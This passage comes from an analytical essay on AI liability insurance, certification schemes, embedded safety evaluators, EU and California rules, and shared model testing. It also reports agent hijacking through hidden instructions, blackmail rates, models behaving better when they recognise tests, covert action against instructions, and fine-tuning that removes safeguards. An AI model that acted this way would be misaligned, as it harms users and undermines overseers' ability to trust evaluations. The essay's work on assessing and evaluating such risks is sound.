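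Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do none of this well. They may charge too little to win business, fail to cooperate on standards, or help customers avoid lawsuits without making anyone safer. In cyber insurance, for example, insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information about breaches hidden, according to research by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that Trout cites. This lowers the insurer's claims but prevents other firms from learning what went wrong.

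Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that a deductible is the absence of insurance for part of the loss, so insurers deserve no credit for the care it produces. Trout answers that even small deductibles can have a disproportionate effect. Abraham and Schwarcz have the better argument in the support-desk example, because under a flat premium the deductible would have to equal the whole $500,000 to restore the firm's original stopping point of 0.46.

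Anaesthesia provides better evidence for Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument. American malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society pooled confidential claims and used them to develop safer practices. Insurers then cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted those practices. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and researchers widely regard the project as a major cause. But anaesthetists could use the lessons from old claims for years, while a firm may have replaced its AI model before anyone finishes studying what went wrong.

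Trout concludes that insurers can do the most good where accidents are catastrophic and harm outsiders, because customers already punish firms for ordinary product failures. On that view, insurers could do more about a support agent's rare leaks than about its wrong answers, if they could price the leaks.

### Exclusions and specialist AI policies

In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced forms that insurers can use to exclude generative AI from general liability cover, the basic business insurance against claims for injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. The forms' definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system trained on data and able to create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.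 A firm with this exclusion therefore loses the same cover regardless of how much published testing its model has had.

Insurers soon began asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force by August.

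The general liability exclusion matters little for the support desk's worst incident, a leak of customer records, because such leaks normally fall under cyber or professional liability insurance. But Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies.

Many other policies do not mention AI. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such "silent" cover. A firm with silent cover may find out whether it is insured only after a dispute over a claim. If the insurer does pay, the firm was insured at a price that did not depend on which model it used, and this arrangement creates the most moral hazard.

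A smaller group of insurers covers AI explicitly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 policies, insurance lines and exclusions. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has covered losses from models that perform worse than promised since 2018. Armilla, which launched a product backed by the Lloyd's of London market in April 2025, emphasises cover for invented answers and wider AI liability. Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public statements, and they warn that contracts may cover less than those statements suggest.

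AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). By mid-2026, specialist policies offered up to $50 million of cover. They were expensive, scarce and often narrow, though insurers were starting to serve smaller customers. In November, Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

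In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for such cover. On a $100,000 premium, a 10% increase is $10,000, which is too little to fund a serious test of one AI agent.

### Whether insurers ask about the model

Insurance can steer a firm towards a better-tested model only if the firm's choice of model affects the price or terms of its cover. In late 2026, there was little sign that it did.

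The undated *AI Software Insurance Underwriting Application* asks software companies whether they develop their own models, fine-tune others' or rely on models hosted by a third party. An applicant could give the same answers after switching from Claude to an untested model on another host. The form is more specific about ordinary security, asking which kinds of access multi-factor authentication protects. The law firm Browne Jacobson suggests that insurers ask whether a customer builds or licenses its AI, but the answer wouldn't identify the model either.

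Trout and colleagues propose a much longer list of questions about how independently an agent acts, whether it deals with customers, what safeguards surround it and who supervises it. Even this list leaves out which model the agent uses. Their focus on the whole system is reasonable, because two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates. But the model matters too. In an experiment they cite, researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar ability and age, and the results varied widely.

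AIUC-1, the standard AIUC maintains for AI agents, could indirectly reflect a firm's choice of model. It has more than 50 controls covering risks such as agent hijacking and unauthorised actions. To earn a certificate, an agent must reach set scores in tests by outside evaluators, who repeat them every quarter. Switching to a model that obeyed hidden instructions should therefore lower the agent's score, even if nobody asked which model it used. However, AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that develop the underlying models.

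Some AI companies already use AIUC-1 to get insurance. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents under a policy that required certification. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) describes Lovable as the first coding-agent platform to earn a certificate. In both cases, the company selling the agent obtained the certificate, so the support desk would benefit if it bought a certified agent, but not if it built its own from downloaded weights.

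Cover can also depend on the supplier. Google Cloud customers can buy explicit AI cover from partner insurers for their "Google-related AI workloads". A firm that moved its agent to a cheaper host could lose that cover, which gives it a reason to stay with Google, though not necessarily to choose a better-tested model.

A firm also has to answer an insurer's questions accurately. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* warns that insurers may not make clear whether they want to know about third-party AI. They can still reject a claim or cancel the policy over a wrong answer. A firm that used Cursor's Composer 2 before Moonshot confirmed Composer 2's origin could not have told an insurer what the underlying model was.

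Individual underwriters may ask more questions in private, particularly before covering a large company, but an ordinary buyer in 2026 had little reason to expect a lower premium for choosing a model with better safety evidence.

### Few claims and short-lived models

Insurers normally set prices from records of past claims, but few claims have involved AI agents, and public databases of AI incidents rarely give costs. Insurers can estimate the cost of an incident from similar losses, since a leak of customer records costs about the same whether an employee or an agent caused it. It is much harder to estimate how often a particular agent will leak records.

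Trout and colleagues suggest that tests can fill the gap. Ordinary trials would show how often an agent fails, and attacks by testers would show how bad a failure could get. Trials can measure common failures, such as wrong answers, but serious incidents are too rare for an affordable trial to measure well. Testers could still learn whether an attack works, then combine that result with an estimate of how often attackers will try it.

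Nuclear insurance shows that insurers can sometimes price rare disasters with very little data. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Later accident records supported the insurers' figure. But nuclear insurers' engineers could inspect the same few plants for decades. An AI insurer has to judge thousands of different systems, and a model may be replaced before a one-year policy covering it expires.

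The tests that insurers already use may also miss the new risks. Erin Kenneally, whose company provides AI-risk evidence to underwriters, says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Kenneally has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible because multi-factor authentication, for example, does not stop an agent that already has access from obeying a malicious email.

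If insurers cannot distinguish safe agents from dangerous ones, they must charge everyone a similar premium, and careful firms may drop out, as owners of good used cars do in Akerlof's model. Economists call this adverse selection. Less-scrutinized models make it worse because insurers have less public evidence to check a customer's claims.

### When thousands of firms use one model

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 support desks that average 0.1 serious incidents each a year, and each incident costs $500,000. The insurer should expect about 100 incidents and $50 million in claims a year. If the incidents are independent, it will very rarely have more than 130 in a year, or $65 million in claims. Premiums of about $83 million would comfortably cover that.

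Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and once every ten years someone finds an attack that works on all of them. The average payout is still $50 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing for nine years and $500 million in the tenth. Insuring more firms that use the same model doesn't help, because it increases the payout in the tenth year.

An insurer can limit this danger by setting low payment caps, insuring itself with a reinsurer, or excluding some losses. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, such as invented answers, outages or systemic defects. But the excluded losses include those that depend most on which model a firm picks. The support desk would be insured against a leak caused by an employee giving its agent too much access, but not one caused by a fault in the model. It would still have its original reason to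 avoid a dangerous model, but no insurer would tell it which models were dangerous. If both causes contributed to a leak, the firm and the insurer could argue for years about which one counted.

Correlated losses might make well-tested models more expensive to insure. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for company access to models. An insurer with many customers on Claude might reasonably prefer its next customer to use a little-known model, because that would spread its risk. The insurer would have to weigh that benefit against knowing less about how the model behaves.

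Open weights can both reduce and increase this risk. The developer of a closed model can repair a fault for all its customers at once, but it can also introduce a fault for all of them. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering and reversed the change a week later, after users complained. A downloaded model stays the same until the firm changes it, so an insurer's test results remain valid for longer. But each firm has to install any repair itself, and attackers can keep using a known weakness against those that don't.

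Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A specialist insurer could then examine a few developers closely rather than thousands of buyers superficially. This would suit disasters too large for a buyer to pay for. However, a country could impose the requirement only on developers within its jurisdiction, so the requirement, like liability, could make foreign models relatively cheaper.

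## How certification and independent testing change the choice

Insurers charge about the same for very different models because they know so little about them. They could learn more from a trusted certificate or a published test, and the support desk could use one to estimate how many more serious incidents a year the cheaper model would cause. But two of the most common kinds of evidence that sellers offer as assurance provide hardly any information about how a model behaves.

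### Certificates, audit reports, tests and disclosures

| Form of assurance | What it examines | What a buyer gets | What it shows about alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI work | A certificate | Very little |
| SOC 2 report | A company's controls over data and systems | An accountant's report, usually confidential | Almost nothing |
| Test of a particular model | What one version did in chosen situations | Findings, sometimes with parts removed | A good deal, for that version and set-up |
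| Legally required disclosure | Whatever the law lists | Public summaries, or nothing if the files go only to a regulator | Depends on the law |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. To earn a certificate, a company needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, assessments of its AI systems' risks and effects, and a routine for auditing itself and fixing problems. An outside certifier checks the records, interviews staff and normally returns every year. The standard sets no limit on how often an agent may obey hidden instructions, and the certifier does not have to run the model. Companies that use AI without developing it can also be certified. The support desk could earn a certificate and keep it after switching to the less-scrutinized model, as long as it documented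 its risk assessment.

Under SOC 2, a framework from the American accountants' professional body, an accountant examines a service company's security controls and, if the company wishes, its controls over privacy, confidentiality and reliability. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. These reports help a firm choose an inference provider because they show whether the provider restricts and logs access to customers' text. But the controls may all work as designed and still not stop an agent with valid access from emailing a customer file to an attacker.

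Only a test of the model itself gives direct evidence about its alignment, and testers usually examine one named model at a time. METR's *Updates* lists separate evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reports in *Scheming research* that it tested Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. Developers arrange many of these tests themselves. OpenAI, for example, has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4.

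### Restaurant grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had scored kitchens before, but diners rarely saw the scores. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change. Scores rose, and customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue increased 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness dropped 20%, more than customers switching to cleaner restaurants could explain, so Jin and Leslie concluded that kitchens had improved.

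The illness result has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit the south of the state before grading began. Hospital admissions then fell similarly in southern counties that had not changed their grading. The higher scores are also ambiguous, because inspectors may be tempted to add a point when it would earn a restaurant an A. The original study is still good evidence that customers use a simple grade when they can see it, but much weaker evidence that grades make food safer.

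When restaurants can choose whether to show a grade, a missing grade is hard to interpret. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary grade cards in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, reports that only 58% of later inspections led to a published grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose them, but among those with an A, the best disclosed less often than the weakest. Bederson and colleagues think some of the best restaurants withheld their grades to signal that they didn't need them. A developer that publishes no safety tests may similarly be hiding bad results or relying on its reputation.

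A good reputation can also weaken the incentive to maintain quality among the companies that share it. Leslie and Jin's *Reputation Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* found that belonging to a chain encouraged good hygiene, but that franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Hosts of a popular open-weight model are in a similar position. A host that leaves out a filter to save money still sells the model as Kimi K3, and customers may blame its developer, Moonshot, for what goes wrong.

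### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong sites

Certification can mislead buyers if careless sellers want the certificate more than careful ones do and the certifier grants it to them. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) studied TRUSTe, a company that sold websites a seal for their privacy practices. It compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with the results of automated tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software. The tests marked 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. Sites with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau did slightly better than average.

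The tests measured something slightly different from what TRUSTe certified, since a site can follow its privacy policy and still send a lot of spam. Visitors probably didn't make that distinction when they saw the seal. In 2014 TRUSTe also settled a Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual reviews of certified sites.

The same thing could happen with AI models. Let aₛ and a꜀ be the shares of safe and careless developers that apply for a certificate, and qₛ and q꜀ the shares of those applicants that pass. For a certified model,

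odds that it is safe = odds before certification × (aₛqₛ) / (a꜀q꜀)

Suppose half of all models are safe, so the odds that a given model is safe are 1 to 1. Of the safe developers, 60% apply for certification and 95% of those pass. Careless developers need the certificate more, so 90% apply, and 80% of those pass an easy test. The odds that a certified model is safe are then 0.57 to 0.72, about 0.8 to 1, and a buyer would do slightly better picking at random from all models. If a harder test passed only 20% of the careless applicants but still passed 95% of the safe ones, the odds would rise to about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance that a certified model is safe.

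### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A certifier that depends on the companies it examines has little reason to make its test harder. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants must hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports and shut down a plant. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and some auditors sold a report for $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

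*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that under this system, 29% of audits falsely showed readings within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below it. The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and placed about half under different rules.

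Plants in the new system could not choose their auditor. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee of about $900 from a common pool, enough to cover the cost of honest measurements. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

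False reports of compliance became 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the choice of auditor. Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. The dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

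Duflo and colleagues changed all the parts at once, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeat measurements are a weak deterrent if an auditor still wins customers by being lenient, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover an honest audit. An auditor that falsified the results of ten visits, each with an independent 20% chance of a re-check, would have only an 11% chance (0.8 to the power of 10) of avoiding every re-check, but that risk deters only an auditor with something to lose.

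These studies suggest four conditions for a test that changes behaviour. People who can act on the result, such as diners or a regulator, have to see it. The tester's income should not depend on pleasing the company it tests. Someone else should re-check part of the tester's work. Finally, the company has to lose something after a bad result, such as customers or its permission to operate.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

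In autumn 2026, the two developers with the best grades in the AI Safety Index began letting outside testers work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a model's final version is too late, because incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in began much earlier in development. The risk also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine through an ordinary customer account. Apollo Research had an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports the argument.

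Anthropic now gives six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Those redactions can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, saying the details could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

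METR nearly meets the condition of an independent payer. It is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, although it acknowledges using a significant number of free tokens from them. It has also published findings that Anthropic would not have chosen. In May, METR (2026) judged that a February risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

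Anthropic's other large arrangement, with the consultancy Accenture, is further from the Gujarat model. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to test its newest models and safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Yet Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence, including financial independence, among the things an evaluator needs. Anthropic has said the money should come from a common pool or a government, but that neither source exists yet. DeepSeek also paid for its own assessment by Concordia AI, though for a fixed fee.

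OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks and terms differ:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert the safeguards around them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
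- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI can ask the assessors to remove confidential information. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce also may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. According to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot have a finding removed just because it is unfavourable, and both groups can explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

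OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the pilot a retreat from Altman's promise.

Of the four conditions, these schemes do best on visibility and, in some cases, on payment. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it hopes for deeper access in 2027, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. An evaluator can therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that doesn't pay it. The schemes have no equivalent of Gujarat's random re-checks, and a bad report mainly harms the developer's reputation. METR's critical reviews suggest that an evaluator with its own funding can resist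 the pressure to please developers, at least for now.

A larger limitation for the support desk is that these assessments mostly concern whether AI could escape human control, and barely cover hijacked support agents or invented refund policies. They also cover two developers that already publish more than most, so the firm learns nothing from them about the cheaper model it is considering.

### One version, one set-up

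Even a small amount of further training can invalidate a model's safety test results. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, removed most of its safeguards. Training on an ordinary, harmless set of instructions also raised the share of harmful requests it answered from about 6% to 31%. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but the result shows why a firm can't assume that the original model's test results apply to its customised version.

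Changing the host can matter just as much, as Kimi K3's very different blackmail rates on two hosts suggest. A useful certificate would therefore need to name the exact weights, the host's filters, the reasoning setting and the tools the agent may use. It should lapse when any of these changes in a way that could affect safety. Certifiers that assess whole agents, such as those for AIUC-1, partly avoid this problem by testing the finished product every quarter, but a vendor could still change the model between tests.

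Some models can also detect when someone is testing them. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. The share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers found that models behaved better when they recognised a test, so part of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use. Auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits in advance, so plants there could similarly turn on their pollution controls just for the visit.

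Unannounced checks are harder to arrange for a model than for a factory, because the model itself takes the test and may detect anything artificial about it. A tester can replay real support messages, check the logs of agents already at work, or examine the model's internals for signs that it has detected the test. Any outsider with the skill and hardware can examine the internals of an open-weight model. None of these methods fully solves the problem. Real messages rarely contain the situations that reveal bad behaviour, and logs cover only what has already happened.

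Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, raises the more basic objection that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). On that view, anyone issuing a pass-or-fail certificate would be claiming more than anyone knows. The objection is weaker for agent hijacking, because testers can count how many attacks succeed. A certifier could start there and publish the attack success rates, leaving each buyer to decide what is good enough.

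### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act (2024) makes some evidence compulsory. Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Only the summary has to be public. If the support desk were in the EU and built its own agent, it would be entitled to the information about the model's abilities and limits, but it would not automatically see the documentation kept for regulators.

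Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that requires large commercial users to make a separate agreement doesn't qualify. That would probably rule out Kimi K3. The exemption can leave a buyer with less information than it needs, because published weights don't describe a model's limitations.

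It also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires independent outside evaluations in most cases. The code concentrates on biological and similar weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A small, cheap model that invents refund policies could fall below the threshold and outside those four subjects.

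The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to withdraw it and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer abroad with no European business may ignore a fine, but an order to withdraw its model could still affect European hosts. The Act mostly does not cover customised versions. Under the guidelines, a company that retrains a model usually takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

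California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more public disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played in them. Like the EU's rules, the law covers the most powerful models, so it doesn't apply to many of the cheap models a firm might choose for routine work.

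### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a developer could do badly in an evaluation without breaking a rule, unless the regulator judged its model dangerous enough to block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Denying approval is the clearest penalty for failing a test, but no American approval rule can stop a foreign company from posting weights online. To affect what American firms use,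 the rule would have to bind the hosts and software vendors that bring such a model to market.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. That would solve the problem of payment, since developers could not choose or dismiss their examiners. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving them a financial reason to fix what the evaluators found. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is longer than many models stay on the market.

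### One test for many buyers

The support desk's own check of the cheaper model would cost $200,000 and turn a first-year gain of $80,000 into a loss of $120,000. Other firms considering the same model would repeat much of the same work. Suppose that $140,000 of the cost goes on testing the model and its host, which buyers could share, and $60,000 on the firm's own permissions, instructions and tools, which they could not. If N firms split the shared part equally, each pays

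$60,000 + $140,000 / N

| Firms sharing the test | Cost to each firm | Support desk's first-year result after migrating and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | −$120,000 |
| 7 | $80,000 | $0 |
| 50 | $62,800 | +$17,200 |
| 1,000 | $60,140 | +$19,860 |

If just seven firms shared the cost of a thorough check, the support desk could do one and still break even in its first year. Sharing the cost would also make the check worth doing for smaller risks. A firm that pays for the whole check and bears $500,000 of each incident gains only if the check prevents at least 0.4 incidents on average. If 50 firms share the cost, preventing about 0.13 is enough.

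Different hosts and versions raise the cost of shared testing only slightly. If 1,000 firms used 20 different combinations of version, host and filters, testing all 20 would cost $2.8 million. Adding each firm's own $60,000 brings the total to $62.8 million, compared with $200 million if every firm worked alone. If each firm handles a million tasks a year, the 20 tests would cost about 0.3 cents per task, compared with 10 cents for the cheaper model itself. METR alone secured commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, enough for roughly 500 such tests, though its donors are paying for other work.

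Each firm has a reason to wait for others to pay for testing, because it can read published results without contributing. A private club of buyers could keep the results to itself, but insurers, courts and smaller firms would not see them. Publicly funded tests such as CAISI's avoid this problem. A small charge on hosts, paid into a common pool, would come closer to what worked in Gujarat, especially if the pool's managers assigned the testers and paid others to repeat some of their work.

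If firms shared a test, any fault it missed would also reach every firm that relied on it. Developers would learn what the test contained and could train their models to pass. The pool would have to keep some tasks secret, replace them often and let buyers with unusual risks run their own tests.

Even a reliable public grade might not change the support desk's decision, because the manager would see the model's grade while customers would bear most of the loss from a leak. In Los Angeles, the diners who saw a restaurant's bad grade were also the people at risk of falling ill. Showing customers the model's grade at the start of each chat would give the manager more reason to act on it.
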